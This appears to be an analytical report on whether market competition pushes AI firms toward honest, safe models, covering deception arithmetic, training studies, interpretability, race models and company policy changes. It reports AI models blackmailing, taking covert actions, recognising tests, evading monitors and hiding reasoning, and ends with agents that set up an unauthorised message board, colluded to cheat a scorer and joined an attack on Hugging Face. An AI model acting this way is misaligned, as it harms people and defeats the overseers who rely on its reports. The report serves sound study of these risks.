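The critic also concedes that, as some research suggests, models that learn to cheat on automatically scored tasks don't readily start cheating in other settings. This is reassuring for people who fear that faked tests will lead to something worse. But it also suggests a problem for a company trying to repair a model, because honesty taught in one setting might not spread to others either.

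### An example with 100 models

In a hypothetical market of 100 models, 80 are honest, 15 deceive people visibly and 5 do so secretly. Customers find out about the 15 and stop buying them.

If the firms discard those 15 models, 5 of the remaining 85 deceive people, so the share of deceivers falls from 20% to 5.9%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining cases are all hidden, so a buyer who judged by complaints would think there were none.

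Firms that have spent a fortune on training a model are more likely to retrain it than to throw it away. The result then depends on how many of the 15 become honest and how many become harder to catch. If a fraction *h* of them turn hidden, the share of deceivers is

(5 + 15*h*)/100.

| What happens to the 15 visible deceivers | Models left | Hidden deceivers | Share of models that deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
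| Firms discard them | 85 | 5 | 5.9% |
| Firms retrain them and none turn hidden | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Firms retrain them and a third turn hidden | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Firms retrain them and all turn hidden | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Customers see the same thing in all four rows because visible deception has disappeared. Retraining leaves a smaller share of deceivers than discarding only if all 15 models become honest. If even one becomes a hidden deceiver instead, 6% of the models deceive people.

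Market pressure makes deception rarer unless all 15 retrained models learn to hide it, but it may still increase the total harm. Hidden deception may do more damage than visible deception because nobody is on guard against it. Suppose it does three times as much. The harm at the start is then 15 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 30 units. If a third of the retrained models hide their deception and the rest become honest, there are 10 hidden deceivers, and the harm is still 10 × 3 = 30 units. If all 15 hide it, the harm doubles to 60.

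Retraining can also make a clean record less informative. Before retraining, 85 models had never been caught, and 5.9% of them deceived people. If a third of the retrained models still deceive people but are no longer caught, 10% of the models with a clean record are deceptive, although the record looks just as good as before.

In the example, retraining does nothing about the 5 models that were secretly deceiving people, which may be too pessimistic. If firms learned to train for honesty in general and applied the method to every model, they might fix some of those 5, and the share of deceptive models could fall below 5%. So it matters a great deal whether training against the failures people have seen also changes behaviour elsewhere.

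### Whether the lesson carries over

Researchers at Anthropic have tested this on their own models. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads in a firm's emails that a manager is about to wipe it, and also that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways to train out such behaviour, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. Not all of this is deception, but a company trying to stop faked tests faces a similar choice of training methods.

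Researchers generated scenarios much like those in a test for misbehaviour, kept about 10,000 in which the AI behaved well, and trained the model on them. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

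Training on near-copies of the test almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test itself, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Anthropic had already used it in products it sold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

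Training on examples of advice worked better. In these examples, the AI has no tools and is under no threat. A user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice lowered the rate as much as about 85 million tokens of material that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best in an older version of the audit.

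The quality of the answers seems to have made most of the difference. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate rose back to 19%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well, and the blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't written with blackmail in mind.

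This is encouraging for anyone who hopes companies will make deeper repairs than complaints require. A company might even prefer the deeper method commercially, because it needed far less data. But Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack where its training encourages that. To stop faked tests, a company would still have to find and correct the rewards that taught the model to cheat.

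Their explanation for the original failure is that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. This was good enough while customers mainly used Claude to chat, but it didn't prepare the model to act as an agent with tools. A company that trains for the situations customers already complain about may run into the same problem each time it sells a new kind of product.

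The best evidence for the hopeful case comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 search the literature, propose a training method, try it on another model for about half an hour and use the results to improve it. Claude tackled ten kinds of failure one at a time, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods reduced all ten. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the method hadn't been tuned on, to audits with longer conversations and to larger models. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well.

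If repairs become this cheap, a firm saves less by leaving a flaw in place, and even a small chance of discovery may make honesty more profitable. But the study covers only failures that researchers can already measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the results, calls measuring the success of alignment research enormously challenging. A method that improves scores on known kinds of deception helps greatly with the 15 visible deceivers in the example, but offers less assurance about the 5 that nobody has caught.

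### Models that recognise a test

A separate audit is a better check than the original test, but a model may recognise the audit too. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, encountered this problem in 2025 when they taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The models learned to reason about these rules before acting.

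The researchers then ran 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold drop in each, at least under test. A few serious failures remained.

However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions and that its absence raised the rate. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement, though it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the models had also learned the rules and cited them. These figures don't show how far covert actions would fall in an office where nothing looked like a test.

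*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) describes older experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to hide harmful behaviour and then gave them standard safety training. The hidden behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models. This suggests that ordinary repairs could leave the 5 secret deceivers untouched. It doesn't show that repairs create new deceivers, because the researchers had trained in the behaviour themselves. Other studies have found that a model trained against a monitor can learn to evade it and keep misbehaving.

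None of these experiments measured what fraction of repaired models go on to hide their deception. Assuming that all of them do seems too pessimistic, given how well the advice training and the automated researchers did, but after Sonnet 4.5 it is hard to believe that none do. Jack Lindsey, who studies the internals of Anthropic's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an insider's judgement rather than an experimental result, but he made it seven months after his colleagues had reported their success with teaching reasons.

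A repair that works only in narrow contexts isn't necessarily concealment, since the model may be just as honest as before in situations the training didn't reach. The result for the customer is similar, though, because the fault disappears where people looked for it and remains elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones (Hubinger 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Someone could therefore accept all the evidence that models behave well today and still doubt that future models will.

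### Looking inside the model

The natural reply is that detection also improves. Customers see only what a model writes and does, but its developer can also examine the numbers inside it as it works. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on this when they call deception an engineering problem. A developer that could interpret those numbers reliably could find and fix deception that no customer can see.

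For decades, as Amodei has written, most people thought it was impossible to understand what happens inside an AI model. Researchers have since made progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity into a description in ordinary English, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together, so a description that leaves out important information scores badly.

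Anthropic used this method to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model took a situation to be a test without saying so. Someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed these cases. OpenAI and Apollo needed this kind of information.

Developers can also change a model's internal activity and observe how its behaviour changes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet, in which a simple way of doing this worked better than complex ones. When Anthropic's researchers made Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to treat its situation as a test, it misbehaved more often in some cases. A company can use this technique to estimate how much of a good score comes from the model recognising the test.

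Inspection can also reveal repairs that only seem to work. Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, for example about cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This supports the critics, since the models had done well on the usual tests, but it also supports the reply, because the researchers found it by looking inside the models. The same approach helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that researchers had deliberately altered.

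Even an imperfect detector could help a great deal. Suppose that, in the table's case where 10 of 100 models secretly deceive people, inspection catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 honest ones. If firms withdrew all 17, only 2 of the remaining 83 models, or 2.4%, would deceive people. But 9 of the 17 alarms would be false, and a firm whose customers had no complaints could easily persuade itself that an alarm about its best-selling model was one of them.

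It would help to know how accurate a deception detector is, but this is hard to measure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that testing a detector requires examples in which a model is known to be deceiving someone. The paper reports that the original hope was to produce such examples by training models to lie, but it suggests that a model trained this way might learn something more like a reflex than a strategy. A detector could catch every such reflex and still miss a model that works out when to lie.

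Some researchers have also become less ambitious about understanding models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer them, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards solving particular safety problems and measuring whether the solutions work. This may still suit customers, who want to know whether an agent lies about its work and don't need a complete theory of the agent.

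One of the easier ways to catch deception is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Better detection therefore has to replace some of what developers are losing before it adds to what they could already see.

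It is also unclear who will pay for inspection. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought it unlikely to raise profits, but Anthropic's experience suggests that this was a little too pessimistic. Lindsey says his team moved towards immediate safety work partly because of recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needed to find out what had caused the incidents and explain it to the public, and this need helped to fund tools that can also find deception people haven't noticed.

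However, those tools are mostly available only to the companies. Outsiders can inspect a model whose weights are public, but a customer who pays for access to Claude or ChatGPT sees only its output. A developer that finds a hidden fault shortly before a release must either delay a product that customers are waiting for or sell one that they would probably be happy with.

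## When rivalry raises spending on safety and when it lowers it

A developer that finds a hidden fault just before a release will probably look at what its rivals are doing. If one of them is about to launch, the developer could lose customers with every week it spends on repairs, so some people worry that competition reduces safety work. But competition can also be a reason to make the repairs, because customers may switch to a rival if the developer's product misleads them.

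Researchers have built mathematical models of how rivalry could raise or lower spending on safety. The models show which assumptions lead to which result, but not what AI companies do in practice. In most of them, researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own choice.

### Firms that pay for their own accidents

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine, but the provider loses nothing directly.

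The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency decides how much further training to pay for, and finally how much to sell. All of them want to make as much profit as possible. More training makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the one before. The amount of training that each deploying firm buys is

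*k* = max(0, *k*<sub>m</sub> − *n*<sup>ρ</sup>), where *k*<sub>m</sub> = (β*bA*/λ)<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>.

Each firm has a target level of safety, *k*<sub>m</sub>, and buys whatever the provider hasn't already supplied. The provider's contribution, *n*, includes the safety the model starts with, and ρ measures how well that contribution carries over to the firm's own task. The target rises with *b*, the accident costs that training can remove, and falls with λ, the price of training. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents, and *A* is how much profit a firm loses when its costs go up.

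Competition affects the target through *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole has only moved them around. The firms therefore aim higher than they would if they were maximising their joint profit. The ratio of the two targets is

[(2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ)]<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>,

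where *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's. With three firms, γ = 0.8 and β = 1, this is the square root of 2.8/1.2, or about 1.53. So if the provider adds no training of its own, each firm's chatbot ends up with about 1.53 times the safety training that would maximise joint profit, counting what the model started with.

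The firms are not necessarily being too careful, because joint profit is a low standard that ignores customers. In the same example, the firms' target is only about 1.01 times the level best for firms and customers together. This comparison still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. If training could prevent most of that harm, including it would make the firms' investment look too low.

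Competing firms invest more than a cartel would, but stronger competition can still reduce the total. With the same figures, going from two firms to three lowers each firm's target by about 8%, because each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. With three firms, making the products more alike lowers the target until γ reaches about 0.73 and raises it after that.

The provider's training helps every firm at once, but the provider collects only part of the benefit, through the fees it negotiates. If it gets half the gain through subscriptions, ρ is 0.5, and the firms are also doing some training, it stops at a quarter of the level that would be best for the industry. The firms would pay it to do more, but each bargains separately and no one arranges the payment. They then make up the shortfall themselves, so the chatbots are no less safe, but several firms pay for work that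 the provider could have done once. If the provider is doing all the training, no one makes up the shortfall.

Tsoy considers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. The model also depends on accidents costing the firm something. If customers notice only a quarter of a chatbot's false answers, *b* might fall to a quarter of its value, which would halve the target when β is 1. If they never notice any, the firm has no reason to pay for training. Rivalry of this kind discourages visible deception but gives firms little reason to look for hidden deception.

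### Choosing among biased models

Competition might protect users even if no company offers an honest model. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who consults several medical AI models, each made by a drug company. Each model's objective includes both the patient's recovery and sales of its maker's drug. The doctor doesn't know which treatment is best, and the models have information that would help.

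In the illustration below, each model adds 3 points to the score of its own company's drug, so company A's model scores drug A higher even though drug B is better for the patient.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 8 |
| Value to company A's model | 9 | 8 |
| Value to company B's model | 6 | 11 |
| Average of the two models | 7.5 | 9.5 |

The average is the patient's benefit plus 1.5 in both columns, so the biases cancel out. The general condition is that some weighted average of the models' aims, plus a constant, comes close to the user's aims, even if no single model does. This condition is easier to meet when there are more models with different biases.

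Each company chooses how its model will converse, knowing that the doctor will respond in her own interest. Collina and colleagues prove three results about the equilibria:

- If a perfectly aligned model could lead the doctor to the best treatment, she also finds it by talking to all the biased ones.
- She does nearly as well if she simply reports her beliefs truthfully and sometimes chooses imperfectly, provided that an aligned model could teach her roughly how good each treatment is.
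- If she tests all the models and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well as with an aligned model, whatever information each side has.

The third result is closest to how a business buys AI. Suppose the doctor were doing badly. Because the average of the companies' aims matches hers, at least one company would also be better off if she had an aligned model. That company could gain by supplying one and winning her as a customer, so the bad outcome wasn't an equilibrium.

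To test whether the condition is realistic, the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one set of instructions, which stood in for a human's values. They used up to 100 reworded versions of the instructions as imperfect copies. The best blend of the copies came much closer to the original than the best single copy did. They got similar results with film ratings and opinion poll answers.

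But biases don't cancel if they all point the same way. If both models in the table added 3 points to whichever drug the doctor already favoured, any average of the two would also add 3 points. Sycophancy may well be a shared bias of this kind, because developers generally train on people's approval. The third result also requires the doctor to work out how well each model would serve her, which a buyer who can't judge a security review even after paying for it can't do.

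### Winning by taking less care

The best-known model of crowding out is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, several teams race to build an AI system powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*, and if there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

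A team values winning safely at 1 and another team winning safely at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that one is ahead in capability by an amount *D*. To overtake a leader that chooses safety *s*, the other team must cut its own safety just below *s* − *D*. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *D*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. So the leader is safe from being overtaken only if

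*s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without losing its lead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to 40%. If enmity stays full and the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%. The risk is highest in a close race between enemies, even though both teams would prefer the winner to be careful.

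This result depends on the strong assumptions that there is one prize, each team decides once, all safety work slows a team down, and there are no customers. But a company that sells coding agents can come second and still make money, and it can lose sales next year over a product it rushed out this year.

### When two firms would both rather stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why stopping is so difficult.

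In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each can stop at any time but cannot restart afterwards. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development carries a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or grows as the technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits.

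Suppose a month of development raises a firm's own profit by 5% and lowers its rival's by 3%. If both firms continue, each gains about 2%, so together they would want to stop once the monthly risk of disaster reached 2%. But each firm ignores the loss it causes its rival, so if the risk grows steadily, both continue until it reaches 5% a month.

The firms do at least stop at that point, provided that each sees immediately what the other does. Past that point, each firm would want to stop if its rival did, so the first to stop can expect the other to follow. If the rival is slow to find out, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. With a long enough delay, there is an equilibrium in which both race for ever and disaster is certain.

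The numbers in the paper are less alarming than its title. In one example, disaster would take a year on average if development never stopped. Racing for ever is an equilibrium only if news that one firm has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other. The researchers then allow for the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If news takes two years, disaster becomes certain only when each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. These figures assume that surviving is extremely valuable because the firms would go on earning for ever. Survival would be worth less to a company that expected to lose its market soon.

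In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) relax the rule against restarting. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets two firms speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Both firms face a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research. Neither firm pays for that research, so rivalry can't reduce it, but the firms can still get ahead of it.

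Whether rivalry raises or lowers spending on safety depends on how large the risk is compared with two thresholds. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit.

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. Even together they gain more from the extra speed than they lose to the risk.
- Between that threshold and (1 − *g*)α, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. The firms prefer the slower one, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
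- Above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. A firm in the lead would rather slow down even if its rival kept racing.

With the same 5% and 3% a month, and safety research moving at half the top speed, the thresholds are 1% and 2.5% a month. Greater danger therefore makes the firms more careful, though one might expect the opposite in a race. The thresholds also lead firms to ignore moderate risks. In this example, both firms would accept a 0.8% monthly risk of disaster, which adds up to about 9% a year.

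Companies usually have unreleased internal models, so a rival may not find out for months that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to the model. The table applies their formula to the same example, with future profits discounted at 3% a month and a constant risk whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

| Monthly risk of disaster | Longest delay at which firms can keep pace with safety research |
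|---|---|
| 0.8% | They race even without a delay |
| 1.2% | About 7 months |
| 1.5% | About 18 months |
| 2% | About 46 months |
| 3% | Any delay |

Secrecy is most harmful when the risk is barely large enough to make slowing down worthwhile. With any delay, racing is also an equilibrium in every row, so even a short delay doesn't guarantee restraint.

### Two, three and four labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which adding competitors makes each lab race harder. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the programming behind AI research and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A lab that reaches the end of this period earlier is more likely to win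 a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's value.

Going slower gives safety research more months to produce results before the most dangerous stage. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. With *N* labs, the reduction it demands is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Each lab counts only one *N*th of the danger its speed creates, but it gets the full benefit of arriving sooner. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, none would lose ground, and a reduction of *r* would be enough.

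| | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted κ until three labs chose to spend half their computing power on capability, so the results aren't forecasts. With 25% in place of 75%, three labs accept a month's delay for a reduction of 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

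The effect of extra labs also depends on whether they add to the total danger. The table assumes that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the required reduction peaks at three labs and falls slightly, to about 8.0%, with four. Labs may then race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more labs are doing something dangerous.

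If one of the three labs slows down as much as a common rule would require, the other two cut their capability spending from 50% to 35%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only slightly, to 57%. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to about 54%, because the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster and spend 75% on capability.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to literal crowding out, because the firms in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to be first, and safety lowers the risk but slows the firm down. If the industry's resources stay the same but more firms share them, more of the total goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each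 firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also raises the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number.

### What separates the two groups of models

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about five things.

The effect of rivalry on safety spending depends partly on who bears the harm. When a travel agency's chatbot misleads a customer, the agency bears the loss and its competitors gain. In the race models, a disaster ruins careful and careless firms alike, so being careful doesn't win customers. Both approaches mostly leave out people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as the shoppers overcharged by the faulty invoices.

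Rivalry is more likely to lower spending on safety when buyers are unlikely to notice the neglect. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which buyers may discover that a developer has neglected safety and refuse to use its product. Suppose two developers share a market worth 12 in each round, and precautions cost 1. If both take precautions, each earns 5. A developer that skips them works twice as fast and takes two thirds of the market, worth 8, unless buyers find out, in which case it earns nothing that round. Ignoring any prize for finishing first, skipping precautions is more profitable if the chance of discovery is below 37.5%. This threshold is far higher than the patient firm's 5.6% in the earlier reputation example because discovery here costs only one round's income.

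The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that how a company makes money could also lead its users to demand more or less safety.

The pressure to race depends on how much a lab gains by being first. In the table of labs, a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from a third to 55%. If a lead mattered half as much, three labs would spend 8% of their computing power on capability instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. An article in Lawfare argues that AI companies have little to gain by racing, because rivals quickly copy what they learn and AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with a market leader. If so, the race models exaggerate the pressure, unless the companies believe the prize is large.

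Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a first-mover advantage can lead to premature releases, but that firms may also wait in order to learn from their rivals' experiments. They find that premature releases are more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

Having more sellers helps a user such as the doctor, who can play more biased models off against one another. But it also leaves each deploying firm with fewer sales to protect and, in most of the race models, makes each lab hurry more. Merging companies to slow the race could make it harder for dissatisfied customers to leave, so no single number of competitors is best for both problems.

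The effect of rivalry on safety spending depends partly on what firms know about one another. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh found that prompt information about a rival's progress helps firms hold back, because they can respond to what they see. But in the earlier model with untrustworthy rivals, faster news can at first make matters worse by tempting each firm to wait until the other has stopped. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability research at once, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Companies usually see a rival's finished product, from which they can judge its capability but not how many weeks it was tested before release.

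## Whether rivalry has cut safety testing at AI companies

The race models predict that a company with close rivals will cut corners on safety. This is hard to check because AI companies don't publish how many hours they spend testing each model. The evidence consists mostly of what testers have told journalists, what companies say about themselves, and changes to companies' written rules. Rule changes are the weakest evidence about testing itself, since a company can relax a rule and still test as much as before.

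### Less time for tests at OpenAI

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days to check a new model, compared with months in the past. Some testers had less than a week to check o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing, and its sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

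These durations are the closest we have to a direct measurement, but they are second-hand and come from one company. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains its rules for models that could cause catastrophes, came out a few days later and similarly explained that better models were arriving more often, so the company needed automated tests that could keep up, with deeper checks from time to time. Automated tests can do in a day what used to take people weeks, so a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one. But a company that set the length of its testing to fit its launch dates would probably give the same explanation.

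Safety researchers at OpenAI had also run short of computing power. In July 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If these accounts are right, OpenAI put products ahead of safety when it allocated resources. Attributing that to rivalry is an inference, because a company without rivals might do the same.

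OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with severe harms, by which it means harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A coding agent that fakes a passed test falls far below that threshold. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion and left it to other policies. We therefore can't judge from a cut in the time for catastrophe tests how carefully OpenAI looked for everyday deceptive behaviour. With the GPT-4o update, the problem was that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

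### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety rules to allow for what other companies do.

| Rule | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on releasing a model | 2023: only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or below | 2025: a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI on a rival's risky release | 2023: no provision | 2025: "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
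| Anthropic on falling behind with safety | 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | 2026: delay development if Anthropic leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant |

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) limited the release and development of models according to their risk. The updated framework changes the release rule less than it appears to, because both versions are based on the risk that remains after safeguards. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may relax them only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announces the change, and if it stays more protective than the rival.

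OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should find out if it happens. Until then, the clause is evidence of how the company thinks about competition, not of a cut in testing. A rule that keeps OpenAI slightly safer than the least careful developer could still let its safety standards fall a long way if each developer had a similar rule and another kept lowering its standards first.

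Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had other reasons too. It had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the US government had not regulated as Anthropic had hoped, and no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

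The change was less sudden than it seemed. In a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic had already written that if a rival passed a danger threshold without proper safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The company also took on new duties in 2026, including regular public reports on the risks of its models.

This is probably the clearest admission by any AI company that rivalry affects its safety commitments, and it is more believable because it makes Anthropic look worse. But Anthropic weakened a promise to stop, so it could still test every model as thoroughly as before and then carry on after a bad result that would once have obliged it to pause. The tests would still have some value, since staff might fix the problems they found, but a failed test would have milder consequences for the company.

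Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on a third-party review which found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. That suggests OpenAI and Anthropic are not exceptions. The review is an outside judgement about commitments, so it adds little evidence about hours of testing. Companies could also weaken their commitments for reasons other than rivalry.

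### The attack on Hugging Face

Within days of that report, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarised it under the same title.

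In the cybersecurity test, each agent was supposed to work alone, and some tasks may have had no solution. One agent that couldn't solve its task set up a message board without permission, and the others used it to help one another cheat. Within hours they had a general method of cheating, but their written reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to reject any answer obtained this way, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

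All this effort was wasted because, as OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to trick a scoring program. But people read the scores, so a successful trick would have misled OpenAI about what its models could do.

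Customers could not have prevented this by complaining, because a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI's own staff had a better chance of preventing it, since one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or grasp what it meant. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it.

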